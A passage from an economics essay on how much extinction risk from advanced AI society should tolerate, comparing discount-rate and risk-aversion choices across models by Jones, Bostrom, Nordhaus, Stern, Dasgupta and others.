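When markets are incomplete, market prices differ from social value. With γ = 4, an extra dollar is worth 3.2 times as much to the household after the singularity as before, because the household has become poorer. If everyone's consumption had risen by 50%, the dollar would be worth only a fifth as much as before. Share prices reflect the household's fear of losing its place in the economy, so an economist who used them to judge whether society would gain from AI would wrongly conclude that a boom was disastrous.

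Policy can also change these prices. If the government promised to tax the AI owners after a singularity and pay the household, the household would have less need for AI shares as insurance, so their price would fall. The required return on them would rise even though nobody had become more impatient or more risk-averse.

The prices in this model contain very little information about extinction risk. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1% and a fifth of singularities kill everyone, AI shares sell for 20.5 times their dividends and other shares for 12.0 times. If the yearly chance is 0.8% and a twentieth kill everyone, the figures are 20.2 and 12.1. An investor could hardly distinguish these cases by price, but the extinction hazard is five times higher in the first, at 0.2% a year compared with 0.04%.

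The price ratios are only an illustration, and high prices for AI companies could also reflect expected profits or excessive optimism.

### Separating risk from timing

Matching two returns is difficult partly because γ controls both aversion to risk, which affects the gap between the returns on shares and bonds, and the wish for steady consumption, which affects the level of interest rates. In 1989, the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed preferences with a separate parameter for each.

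Under Epstein–Zin preferences, people can be very averse to risk without demanding a high interest rate when they expect growth. This makes a low safe rate much easier to explain, but it does not by itself explain the high return on shares. With only ordinary fluctuations in consumption, matching that return would still require a risk aversion of about 150, so the model also needs disasters or some other large risk.

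A similar separation would make Jones's cutoffs less dependent on interest rates. With log utility and ρ = 1%, the future without the AI is worth half as much as the future with it, so the cutoff is 50%. Suppose the planner is also averse to risk in total welfare, as in Bommier and colleagues' climate model, and compares expected square roots of welfare. The cutoff then falls to 1 − √0.5, or 29%, while the riskless interest rate stays the same.

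In the standard Epstein–Zin formula, however, if extinction has a value of zero and risk aversion is above 1, any chance of extinction makes the whole prospect as bad as certain extinction, so the cutoff is zero. To avoid this, a modeller would have to add something like Jones's constant ū, and would again need evidence or an ethical argument to set it.

Jones, Growiec and Prettner, and Chen all use a single γ for both purposes. Some climate economists use separate parameters. Dietz and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Daniel and co-authors that used Epstein–Zin preferences and found that greater risk aversion raised the estimated cost of carbon emissions. That study treated growth as certain apart from climate damage, so cutting emissions insured against a poorer future.

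## Should the preferences of people alive today set the tolerable risk?

Stern's objection that future people have no part in today's markets also applies to wages for dangerous work and to survey answers, which reflect only the preferences of people alive now. A descriptive calibration therefore gives weight to later generations only to the extent that living people care about them.

Some of that care does affect market data, because parents save for their children. Suppose every parent gives a child's welfare 80% of the weight of their own, and a generation lasts 30 years. The weight on descendants then falls by about 0.7% a year, and people ten generations away get 11%. An economist could estimate this ρ from savings without making an ethical judgement about the future. But bequests only show how much parents want their heirs to be richer, not how much they care whether humanity continues.

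Two papers rely almost entirely on the interests of living people and seem to reach opposite conclusions. Jones's spending paper supports very large budgets for AI safety, while Bostrom's paper on timing finds that people may gain from launching superintelligence soon, even at a high risk of extinction.

### Safety spending on selfish grounds

Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, this could justify spending 5% to 10% of income each year to avoid it.

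For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

How much to spend also depends on how much safety money can buy. In the baseline, extinction has a 1% chance of happening at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. With γ = 2, ρ of about 1% a year and no weight on future generations, the calculation has four steps:

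1. In ten years, a typical 40-year-old will have about 30 years left instead of 40, so Jones lowers the value of their life from $10 million to $7.5 million.
2. After discounting, this is worth about 120 years of today's consumption.
3. Removing the removable half of the risk is therefore worth 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 years of GDP. (The model treats GDP and consumption as equal.)
4. Each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before, and giving it up hurts more. The best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

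The next table shows how the best budget changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption (baseline) | Lower value | Budget, % of GDP | Higher value | Budget, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3 | 2% | 23.2 |
| Share of risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9 | 80% | 20.8 |
| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates (50%) | 20% | 7.2 | 80% | 12.5 |
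| Value of life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3 | $15 million | 20.2 |
| Years until the danger (10) | 5 | 16.9 | 20 | 10.2 |

More effective spending can reduce the best budget, because less money is then enough to remove most of the removable risk.

In some cases the best safety budget is zero. Under Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent on safety yields roughly $3 of benefits in the baseline. The benefits fall below $1 if spending is only a fifth as effective, if it can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or if the extinction risk is 0.1%.

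In Jones's 10 million random draws of these five inputs, the risk ranges from 0 to 2% and the share of it that can be removed ranges from 0 to 100%. The best budget averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the draws and zero in 33%. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP and the best budget is zero in only 13% of the draws. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not estimates of how likely safety spending is to be worthwhile.

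With the value of life fixed, the discount parameters change the budget only a little. Solving Jones's equation with Stern's ρ of 0.1% gives a budget of 16.8%, compared with 15.3% for Nordhaus's 1.5%. Raising γ from 1 to 3 lowers the budget from 18.0% to 14.2%.

Counting future generations has a larger effect on the budget. If Jones counts a future population the size of today's, the baseline budget rises from 15.8% to 29.5%, the average across the random draws rises to 18.4%, and the share of draws with a budget of zero falls to 15%. Counting ten such populations in the same equation would raise the baseline budget to about 49%.

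### Life expectancy and the case for launching soon

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, so he counts the deaths that occur while we wait as a reason against delay. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

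His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching with an extinction probability δ raises life expectancy if

(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

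This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. With ρ = 3%, which Bostrom calls a medium rate, 40 years of life expectancy are worth about 18 discounted years and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit on tolerable risk falls to 44%. Bostrom does not defend the 3% with market data or an ethical argument, but he excludes mortality from it because his model already accounts for deaths separately.

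### How long to wait

Most of the paper concerns a more realistic choice, in which safety research lowers the risk while people wait. The drawback of waiting is that 2.5% of people die each year in the model.

Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But about 2% of today's people would die during that year instead of surviving the launch, so waiting would no longer increase life expectancy.

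The next table gives the best delay in years for three levels of initial risk, calculated from the formulas in Bostrom's appendices at this rate of progress.

| Assumptions | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| ρ = 3% | 2.6 | 11.3 | 15.8 |
| ρ = 3%, life after AI twice as good | 0 | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra life | 1.1 | 8.4 | 12.5 |

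If AI only lengthens life, discounting makes people more cautious, because most of the extra years are far away while an AI catastrophe could kill them soon. If AI makes life better as well, discounting also makes people want that improvement sooner. When life after AI is twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, raising ρ from zero to 3% shortens the best delay from 9.2 years to 6.7.

The last row assumes that utility is proportional to discounted years of life raised to the power of 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling those years then multiplies utility by 1.67 instead of 2, which makes people more cautious about risking the years they already expect. This curvature applies to the length and quality of life, so it is separate from γ, which applies to consumption.

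The speed of safety research can matter more than any of these preferences. With a starting risk of 50% and no discounting, the best delay is 9.4 years if research removes 10% of the risk each year and 3.9 years if it removes 50%. If research removes only 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after developers build a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then test that system. In his more detailed models, the best policy is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. If developers can also run informative safety tests, they should base the length of the pause on the results.

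He leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work and says his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. He also warns that attempts to impose a pause could backfire, for example by moving development to less cautious countries or into secret military programmes.

### Why one starting point supports both conclusions

Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer, while Bostrom takes the speed of safety research as given and asks when to launch.

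They also assume different gains in lifespan. Jones's baseline values the years that people would expect to live without AI, while Bostrom assumes that success extends remaining life expectancy 35-fold. Longer lives would strengthen both conclusions. They would make safety spending more valuable in Jones's model, because extinction would destroy more, and make people willing to accept more risk in Bostrom's, because a successful launch would bring more. Jones's earlier finding that lower death rates raise the acceptable extinction risk follows the same reasoning as Bostrom's model.

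Someone could therefore support both a large safety budget and a fairly early launch. If more funding let safety research remove 50% of the remaining risk each year instead of 10%, the risk at the best launch date in Bostrom's undiscounted model would fall from 19% to 3%. With a starting risk of 50%, the best launch date would also come about five years earlier.

Bostrom's conclusion depends more on how much longer people would live. With a starting risk of 50% and safety research cutting it by the original 10% a year, the best delay would be 19.5 years rather than 9.4 if success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60. Medical progress without superintelligence would also justify a longer wait. If it doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the best delay would be about 15 years, and the risk at launch would be 10%.

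### People who are not yet born

Both arguments leave out future generations. Including them would only raise Jones's budget, but it would weaken Bostrom's case for an early launch, because waiting harms future generations far less than it harms people who are now growing old.

A planner who cared only about humanity's survival would compare the risk from AI with the risk that something else causes extinction during the delay. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by D. Binder that makes this comparison. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and safety research again removes 10% of the AI risk each year, the planner should wait until the AI risk falls below about 0.9%, compared with 19% in the person-affecting model. Starting from 50%, this takes almost 38 years instead of about nine. Bostrom's 2003 work on future generations also found that very long delays could be worthwhile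 if they reduced the risk of extinction.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of using his stated limits to deflect criticism. Readers may treat the calculations as advice, he argues, and Bostrom can then reply that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. In Bostrom's defence, philosophers often work out the consequences of a view without endorsing it. Readers who give the person-affecting view some weight need to know what it implies, although the results cannot show how much weight it deserves.

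Some people reject the objection itself. *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes that AI needs a different moral framework from housing policy, medicine or war. Governments usually judge those policies mainly by their effects on people who are alive or soon will be. This is a reasonable argument about consistency, but an AI catastrophe could prevent all later generations from existing, which most housing policies cannot do. In some areas, such as nuclear waste storage, governments also plan for people not yet born.

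### From a small personal risk to everyone's death

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks. Someone who requires an extra $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not necessarily accept certain death for $10 million.

Under the utility functions used earlier, the required compensation can rise quickly. Suppose a person values a year of life at 6 years of consumption and is considering a one-time risk of death in return for a permanent rise in consumption.

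| Risk of death | Rise in consumption required, γ = 1 | Rise in consumption required, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 95% | 200% |
| 14% | 166% | 4,200% |

For risks of the size workers usually face, the two functions are indistinguishable. At 14% they differ enormously, and with γ = 2 no amount of money would compensate for a risk above one in seven. At Jones's baseline risk of 1%, the choice of function hardly matters. Bostrom's examples use risks of 20% or 50%, far outside the range that ordinary wages cover, although he measures the benefit in years of life instead of money.

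Evidence about lifespan has a similar limit. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. His medium curvature is consistent with this, but it still implies that a person would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their discounted lifespan. Surveys about treatments that add a few years cannot establish whether people would take such a gamble.

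Extinction also differs from a large number of separate deaths. When a worker dies in an accident, their family and society continue. Wages for dangerous jobs reflect some concern for the family, but they cannot reflect the loss of everyone who might remember the worker or carry on the work. Jones's earlier model treated the two alike, equating a 10% chance of extinction with the certain death of a tenth of the population.

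Bostrom allows the same substitution in a footnote, letting the probability of doom stand for the expected share of people who die. Critics point out that this implies approving a policy few people would find acceptable. If a launch were certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% lives of 1,400 years, it would be a gain in the simple model, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56.

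A defender can reply that the model only calculates life expectancy. If nobody knows who will survive, each person faces the same odds as in a 96% chance of extinction. That is correct about self-interest, but a government acting on it would also have to justify the killing. The example therefore counts against using life expectancy as the only test of a policy, even among people alive today.

### What living people want besides longer lives

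Many living people want their children to thrive and humanity to continue, so a model based only on their own lifespans leaves out some of their preferences. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, because grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren might want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Haggstrom objects that this covers only relatives who are already alive, and says he cares about future generations too.

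Even moderate concern for humanity's survival would change Bostrom's results. With a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting, the best delay before launch for a purely selfish population is 9.4 years. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity safer, they could wait almost 20 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. A model can therefore use the preferences of living people without ignoring the future, but the modeller would need evidence about how much people would sacrifice for it.

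Asking people directly could provide evidence of how much risk they would accept. Häggström predicts that if someone asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a thousand-year life, most would reject the question with an expletive instead of answering 95%, 20% or even 1%. He gives no survey data to support this. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. That survey asked how large the risk is, not how large a risk people would accept.

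A survey of how much AI risk people would tolerate would have to specify what they would get in return and what would happen if nobody built the AI. Respondents who answered "none" might not mean it literally, since they accept small risks of death when they drive or take a more dangerous job for higher pay. Their answers could still reflect views that wages don't measure, such as a belief that no company has the right to impose the risk.

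Häggström treats consent as a separate requirement. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Bostrom's surgery analogy is weakest on this point, because a patient chooses whether to have an operation. A supporter of an early launch could answer that waiting also causes deaths among people who did not agree to wait. A global vote would count the preferences of both groups, but not those of people who are not yet born.

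### Young and old, rich and poor

Living people also disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Bostrom expects older, sicker and poorer people to gain most from an early launch, because they have less to lose and may not survive a long delay.

His formula can illustrate how the tolerable risk varies with age, although it assumes a constant death rate, which is unrealistic for any one person. With a starting risk of 50%, safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting, someone with 10 years left should want to wait about four months and accept a 48% risk, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%.

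Poverty similarly shortens the best delay if AI would improve poor people's lives more. With ρ = 3%, the best delay is 6.7 years for a person whose life would become twice as good and 4.1 years for one whose life would become ten times as good. This assumes that the poor would receive their share of the benefits, which Bostrom doesn't try to establish.

The safety budget in Jones's model also depends on income. If γ is 2 and a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption to the average American, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best budget for a society of such people would be about 6% of GDP instead of 15.8%. Using the average American's value of life for the whole world would therefore overstate what poorer people would choose to pay.

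Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier launch. One exception he considers is the view that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. The young would then have more to lose than the old, so the best launch date would be later. He rejects this view, arguing that people may value old age less today mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, in which over two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

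A government could base the tolerable risk on the average preference, the majority's preference or an average that gives more weight to the worst-off, and each rule could give a different result. Data on what people want can be used to apply these rules, but choosing between them requires an ethical or political judgement.

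## Do the arguments for each approach still hold when the loss is extinction?

Climate economists defended their discount parameters with arguments about investment, saving, fairness between generations and democracy. In all of these arguments they assumed that people would be alive in later centuries, whether richer or poorer, but some of the arguments still hold without that assumption.

### Compensating later generations

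Nordhaus argued that investing at the market return could help later generations more than cutting emissions would. This opportunity-cost argument holds only if those generations exist to receive the proceeds.

That condition fails when deploying an AI risks extinction. Suppose a government deploys an AI with a 10% extinction risk and sets aside $1 trillion at 5.5% to compensate later generations. After a century the fund holds about $211 trillion, but it can't compensate anyone who lost from the deployment. If humanity has died out, there is nobody to pay, and if it has survived, the money goes to people whom the AI has already made rich.

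Extinction is the extreme case of an irreversible loss, and supporters of discounting at market returns had already limited their argument to losses that money can repair. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), Arrow accepted market returns as a guide to small projects but left irreversible investments aside. Stern's team objected in *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)* (Dietz, Hope and colleagues, 2007) that many effects of warming are irreversible and that nobody knows what investments will earn over a century.

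The alternative investment may also add to the danger. Dasgupta (2008), in *Discounting Climate Change*, notes that energy-intensive industries can be profitable for investors while making society poorer, because market returns leave out the damage. The same could be true of AI companies. Suppose investing $1 trillion in AI development earns 10% in its first year but adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction. At $10 million a life, the added risk costs 340 million Americans $340 billion, or 34% of the investment. The 10% private gain is then a 24% social loss, before counting anyone outside the United States.

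The opportunity-cost argument still holds when the choice is between ways of spending a fixed safety budget. If the danger is ten years away, $100 million invested at 5.5% grows to $171 million by then. Spending the money now is better only if a dollar of early research reduces the risk by at least 71% more than a dollar of late research. If there is also a 2% chance each year that the catastrophe comes early and makes the savings useless, early research has to be only about 40% more effective per dollar. This comparison doesn't require a discount rate for lives, because both options are meant to achieve the same reduction in extinction risk.

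Market returns also affect the cost of safety. Dasgupta recommends giving extra weight to money that a public project diverts from productive investment. A dollar that would have earned 5.5% forever is worth $2.75 of consumption at a discount rate of 2%. If a fifth of a safety budget would otherwise have gone into such investments, each dollar of the budget costs $1.35 of consumption. This makes prevention somewhat more expensive but doesn't reduce the value of what prevention protects.

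### How much should a patient society save?

Critics also argued that Stern's parameters would require people to save an absurdly large share of their income. The calculation is simplest in an economy where output is a fixed fraction, r, of total wealth.

1. If society saves a share s of its output, wealth grows at the rate s × r, and so does consumption.
2. By the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + γg, the best growth rate is (r − ρ)/γ.
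3. The two growth rates have to be equal, so the best saving rate is

s = (r − ρ) / (γr)

With Stern's parameters and a return of 4%, the implied saving rate is (4 − 0.1)/4, or 97.5% of output. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, called that figure "patently absurd"; Britain was then saving about 15% of its output.

The next table shows the same calculation for returns of 5.5%, which Nordhaus matched, and 30%, which advanced AI might make possible.

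| ρ | γ | Saving rate at a 4% return | At 5.5% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Stern) | 1 | 97.5% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| 3.5% | 1 | 12.5% | 36% | 88% |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 2 | 31% | 36% | 47.5% |

As the return rises, the best saving rate approaches 1/γ, whatever ρ is. Arrow derives the same limit for a society with no pure time preference. Impatience (ρ) can keep saving low at today's returns, but it has little effect at a return of 30%, so after AI the best saving rate depends almost entirely on curvature (γ).

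A high saving rate doesn't always mean hardship, though. At a 30% return, the same wealth produces 7.5 times as much output as at 4%. Under log utility, optimal consumption is ρ times wealth whatever the return, so consumption doesn't change at first when AI arrives, and all the extra output is saved. A society with ρ = 3.5% could save 88% of its output without consuming any less than a society that saves 15% today.

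Stern's planner would cut that society's consumption by 97%, from 3.4% of wealth to 0.1%. The average American would live on about $1,400 a year. Consumption would take about 90 years to recover at a 4% return, but only 12 years at the 30% return after AI. With γ = 2 and the same ρ, consumption would more than quadruple as soon as the return rose to 30%.

Stern's team replied that the absurd saving rates come from leaving out technical progress, a point they credit to the economist Brad DeLong. If workers become more productive every year at no cost, society doesn't have to save to make later generations richer. Extra machines are also less useful when there are too few workers to run them. In the standard model with these features, a planner with log utility and ρ near zero saves about a third of income, roughly capital's share. Dasgupta answered that his measure of wealth already includes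 knowledge and skills, so progress isn't free in his model.

DeLong's reply works for today's economy but much less well for one run by AI. If machines can do all the work, extra machines don't become less useful for lack of workers. Capital's share of income then approaches 100%, and the planner's saving rate rises with that share. After a takeover, Growiec and Prettner's economy grows about as fast as computing hardware accumulates and is close to the simple economy in Dasgupta's calculation.

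Smith, in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, separates two objections to the Stern Review's discount parameters. Dasgupta objects that people should not save as much as the parameters imply, and Weitzman objects that people do not actually save that much. Only Dasgupta's objection carries over to models of AI catastrophe, because there are no data on how people save when returns are 30%.

The saving argument is therefore a problem for prescriptive modellers who combine a near-zero ρ with log utility. They can raise γ to between 2 and 3 or higher, as Dasgupta proposes, or raise ρ, as Arrow does. Arrow tentatively suggests a ρ of about 1% with a γ of 1.5, but these values still imply saving 50% of output at a 4% return and 64% at a 30% return.

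These two repairs lead to very different decisions about extinction. In Jones's model with 10% growth, Arrow's parameters give a cutoff of 8.7%, while Dasgupta's give one between 0.15% and 0.5% if ρ is 0.1%. The saving test can't be used to choose between them because it only concerns how to share consumption among generations that exist, not the value of survival.

### Does a date of birth matter?

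Ramsey called discounting for time alone indefensible. Dasgupta agrees, but notes that Ramsey gave no argument for this belief. Arrow gives the argument that a moral judgement may treat people differently only because of a morally relevant property, and being born later isn't one. Sidgwick, Stern and the philosopher John Broome take similar positions. Dietz, Hope and colleagues describe pure time preference as discrimination by date of birth. At ρ = 2%, for example, someone born in 2008 gets half the weight of someone born in 1973.

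The argument for giving people equal weight whenever they live is strong when those people will exist. In climate policy, for example, it means that a flood should not be ignored just because its victims will live in 2150. But extinction prevents later people from being born, so it does not leave them worse off than their ancestors in the way a flood does. Someone could give equal weight to everybody who ever lives and still deny that it is better for more people to live.

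Setting ρ = 0 implies a very large loss from extinction only if the planner also assumes that additional happy lives make the world better. Jones makes this assumption by adding up the welfare of everyone alive at each date. Many people accept it, but it does not follow from impartiality between birth dates. Impartiality also does not always favour caution, because a lower ρ raises the risk cutoff under log utility.

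Arrow accepts the case for impartiality but thinks people need not be completely impartial. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he argues that morality allows people to give extra weight to their own interests. A generation may therefore care more about itself than about its successors, although Arrow gives all later generations equal weight.

When the loss is extinction, even a small weight on each later generation can add up to a large total. Suppose living people give every later generation 10% of the weight they give themselves. If other dangers leave humanity another 1,000 years on average, about 33 generations are still to come. If their lives are about as good, together they count for 3.3 times as much as the living.

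The positive discount rate that Arrow defends describes the outcome of a game between generations. Each generation decides how much to save, knowing that the next will decide what to do with its inheritance. Economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had shown that the resulting path of saving looks as if everyone discounted the future at a constant rate, even if nobody does. This result depends on each generation controlling only what it leaves to the next. A generation that causes extinction decides for all its successors, so the game's discount rate is the wrong one for valuing their loss.

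In *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen defends a different kind of partiality, "discounting for kinship", which gives closer generations more weight than distant ones. He thinks most of its apparent limitations disappear for decisions by the whole global community. Deploying an AI that could kill everyone is such a decision, so his defence is strongest in this case.

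Kinship is a good reason to help children before great-great-grandchildren when their interests conflict, but preventing extinction protects both. Even if each generation gets 80% of the weight of the one before, all later generations together count for four times as much as the living.

Discounting by kinship can make a late extinction more acceptable than an early one. If each 30-year generation gets 80% of the weight of the one before, people two centuries from now get about 23% of the weight of people today. That weight is too high to justify accepting certain extinction in 200 years, which is what Growiec and Prettner's preferred parameters imply we should do.

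Ramsey was relaxed about extinction in the distant future. Arrow quotes a talk to friends at Cambridge in which Ramsey said that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that "its present value at compound interest is almost nothing". At ρ = 1.5%, extinction in 1,000 years would destroy less than a millionth of the future's discounted value, while extinction in ten years would destroy 86% of it. Ramsey was thinking of the end of the solar system, so his remark offers little reassurance about a technology that could arrive within a decade or two.

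Whether partiality permits a risk of ending the line of descendants depends on where the risk comes from. Arrow wanted to protect the living from ruinous demands. That is a good reason for people to refuse to spend almost everything they have on preventing a natural catastrophe, but a much weaker reason for them to create a new risk to others in order to become richer. Similarly, a parent may spend more on their own child than on a stranger's, but may not endanger the stranger's child for extra income.

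The best argument for extending the permission is Bostrom's point that if we wait, people will die whom AI might have saved, but this doesn't support risking extinction for consumption alone.

### Who has the authority to choose?

Economists who base discount parameters on market behaviour have a serious objection to the prescriptive approach. An economist is no better placed than anyone else to decide what later generations deserve, and a government that adopts an economist's ethics may impose them on people who disagree. Dasgupta takes this objection seriously even though he favours a ρ near zero. He sees a "fine dividing line between ethical thinking and authoritarian impulses", and he calls Nordhaus's calibration democratic because it draws on how people save, educate their children and vote. He thinks the view of a citizen who disagrees with him about ρ should count as much as his own.

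Prescriptive economists reply that using market data to settle the question is also an ethical choice, because interest rates can't show that they ought to guide policy. Markets also give more influence to people with more money, and reflect what people do as savers, which may differ from what they would support as citizens. According to Dasgupta, Broome argues that democracy requires debate and deliberation as well as voting. Dasgupta finds this condescending, since citizens already read the news and argue about it. But Dietz, Hope and colleagues object more specifically that there is no market in which a generation decides together how it should provide for the next.

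Extinction makes this complaint stronger, because no household can change humanity's chance of survival by saving more. A household that cares enormously about extinction might still save an ordinary amount.

The worry that economists will impose their ethics on the public also becomes stronger, because voters can repeal a carbon tax they dislike but can't reverse an extinction. In Jones's model, choosing γ = 2 instead of γ = 1 can change the tolerable risk more than a hundredfold. Few people would want an economist to make that choice for them, whether on ethical grounds or from bond prices.

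Each side's criticism of the other therefore holds. The public has a claim to decide how much risk to accept, but analysts can't infer its decision from market returns. They can show what different parameters imply and leave the choice to a political process. Dasgupta similarly recommends testing values of ρ he doesn't believe in.

### Reasoning from conclusions back to parameters

Few people have a direct sense of whether γ should be 1.5 or 2.5. In 1965, the economist Tjalling Koopmans warned against fixing a discount rate before knowing what it implies, and economists on both sides have followed his advice. Dasgupta compares checking such implications to running laboratory experiments and links it to John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together.

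Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, imagines that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce world output by 0.01% from 2200 onwards. He calculates that Stern's parameters would justify spending 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. He considers this absurd and concludes that something is wrong with the parameters.

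A similar test for extinction uses the same assumptions as the earlier cutoffs. Suppose a measure would lower a one-time extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points. With Stern's parameters, it would be worth giving up 93% of one year's consumption for the measure. Raising γ to 2, which makes saving rates reasonable, lowers this figure only to 41%, which is still too large. With Nordhaus's parameters, the figure is about 4%.

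The 93% figure is hard to accept, but it is a weaker objection to a near-zero ρ than Nordhaus's original wrinkle example. That example is absurd partly because the people who benefit are very rich and would lose almost nothing without the sacrifice. Extinction would take everything from everyone, so someone who firmly believes in treating generations equally could reasonably keep ρ near zero and accept a large sacrifice.

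Tests can also conflict. Saving rates suggest a higher γ, but the same parameter governs how much a society should redistribute among people alive today. At γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 25 times as much to one person as to another who is five times richer. Dietz, Hope and colleagues point out that a transfer from the richer person to the poorer one would then be worthwhile even if 95% of the money were lost. In Dasgupta's example, one person lives on $360 a year and another on $36,000. At γ = 3, a 1% loss for the poor person is as bad as a 93% loss for the rich one. Dasgupta thinks concerns about incentives distort people's reactions to such transfers, and he trusts the saving test more.

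He also suggests letting γ rise as people grow richer, which could reconcile some of these judgements. For decisions about extinction, the utility function could then have low curvature at today's incomes and still be bounded above in a very rich future. But the modeller would have to choose more parameters, most of them for levels of wealth that nobody has experienced.

Jones reasons in the same way when he rejects log utility because it accepts almost certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. This is legitimate if people are more confident in their judgement about the test case than in the parameter, and if the test case differs from the decision the model has to make. Saving rates meet the second condition best, because they have nothing to do with extinction. They also count against log utility with a near-zero ρ, which gives Jones some support. His own example is closer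 to the model's decision, but it does not settle how much risk to accept for 10% growth.

The method becomes circular when the test case is the decision itself. Suppose a modeller already believes humanity should accept at most a 1% risk for 10% growth. With ρ at 1.5%, setting γ to about 3.6 produces a cutoff of 1%. Reporting that cutoff as a result would be misleading, because the modeller chose γ to produce it.

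Even then, the model is somewhat useful for extending the verdict to other cases. With the same parameters, raising AI growth from 10% to 30% increases the cutoff only from 1.0% to about 1.2%. Someone who accepts the original verdict but would take a 10% risk for the faster growth can see that these two judgements are inconsistent under the model, and can reconsider one of them or the model itself.

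If the modeller has no such further question, it is more honest to drop the parameters and argue for the 1% limit directly. Nordhaus made this point about economists who wanted a low discount rate for climate policy alone. He asked why they would not simply impose a limit on warming if their real aim was to keep it below a dangerous level. Stern's team came close to agreeing in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Dietz, Anderson and colleagues, 2007). They thought it dangerous to let policy depend mainly on a few highly simplified parameters, and they based their case on the severity of the risks and the duties of one generation to the next.

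## Which conclusions do not depend on the discount rate?

The choice of ρ matters when one option is better in some years and worse in others. If an option is at least as good as the other in every year, no weighting of the years can make it the worse choice. Toby Ord calls comparisons that give the same result at any discount rate "robust longterm comparisons".

For example, suppose a government can fund one of two programmes. The first lowers a one-time extinction risk from 10% to 9%. The second raises everyone's welfare by 1% in every future year. The first programme raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%, which raises expected welfare in every future year by 1.1%. The first programme is better at any ρ because ρ scales both gains equally, as in Jones's simple model.

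The comparison only works in units of welfare, though, and comparing extinction risk with money still requires a value for γ. For an average American today, 1% more welfare requires about 6% more consumption, whether γ is 1 or 2. But for people a thousand times richer, it requires 14% more consumption under log utility (γ = 1) and is impossible at γ = 2, because utility then has an upper bound and they are already within 1% of it.

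An option that is worse in some years can still be at least as good overall at every ρ of zero or more if its gains come early enough. This holds whenever the running total of its gains and losses never falls below zero, because later years never count for more than earlier ones.

### Why standing still is not safe

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for conclusions about the speed of technological progress that hold at any discount rate. They distinguish state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists, from transition risk, which builds up as people develop new ones.

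For state risk, the argument has three steps:

1. The chance that humanity ever destroys itself depends on the sum of the extinction hazards in all future years.
2. Each level of technology contributes its yearly hazard times the number of years humanity spends at that level.
3. Faster progress means fewer years at every level. Doubling the speed halves the sum.

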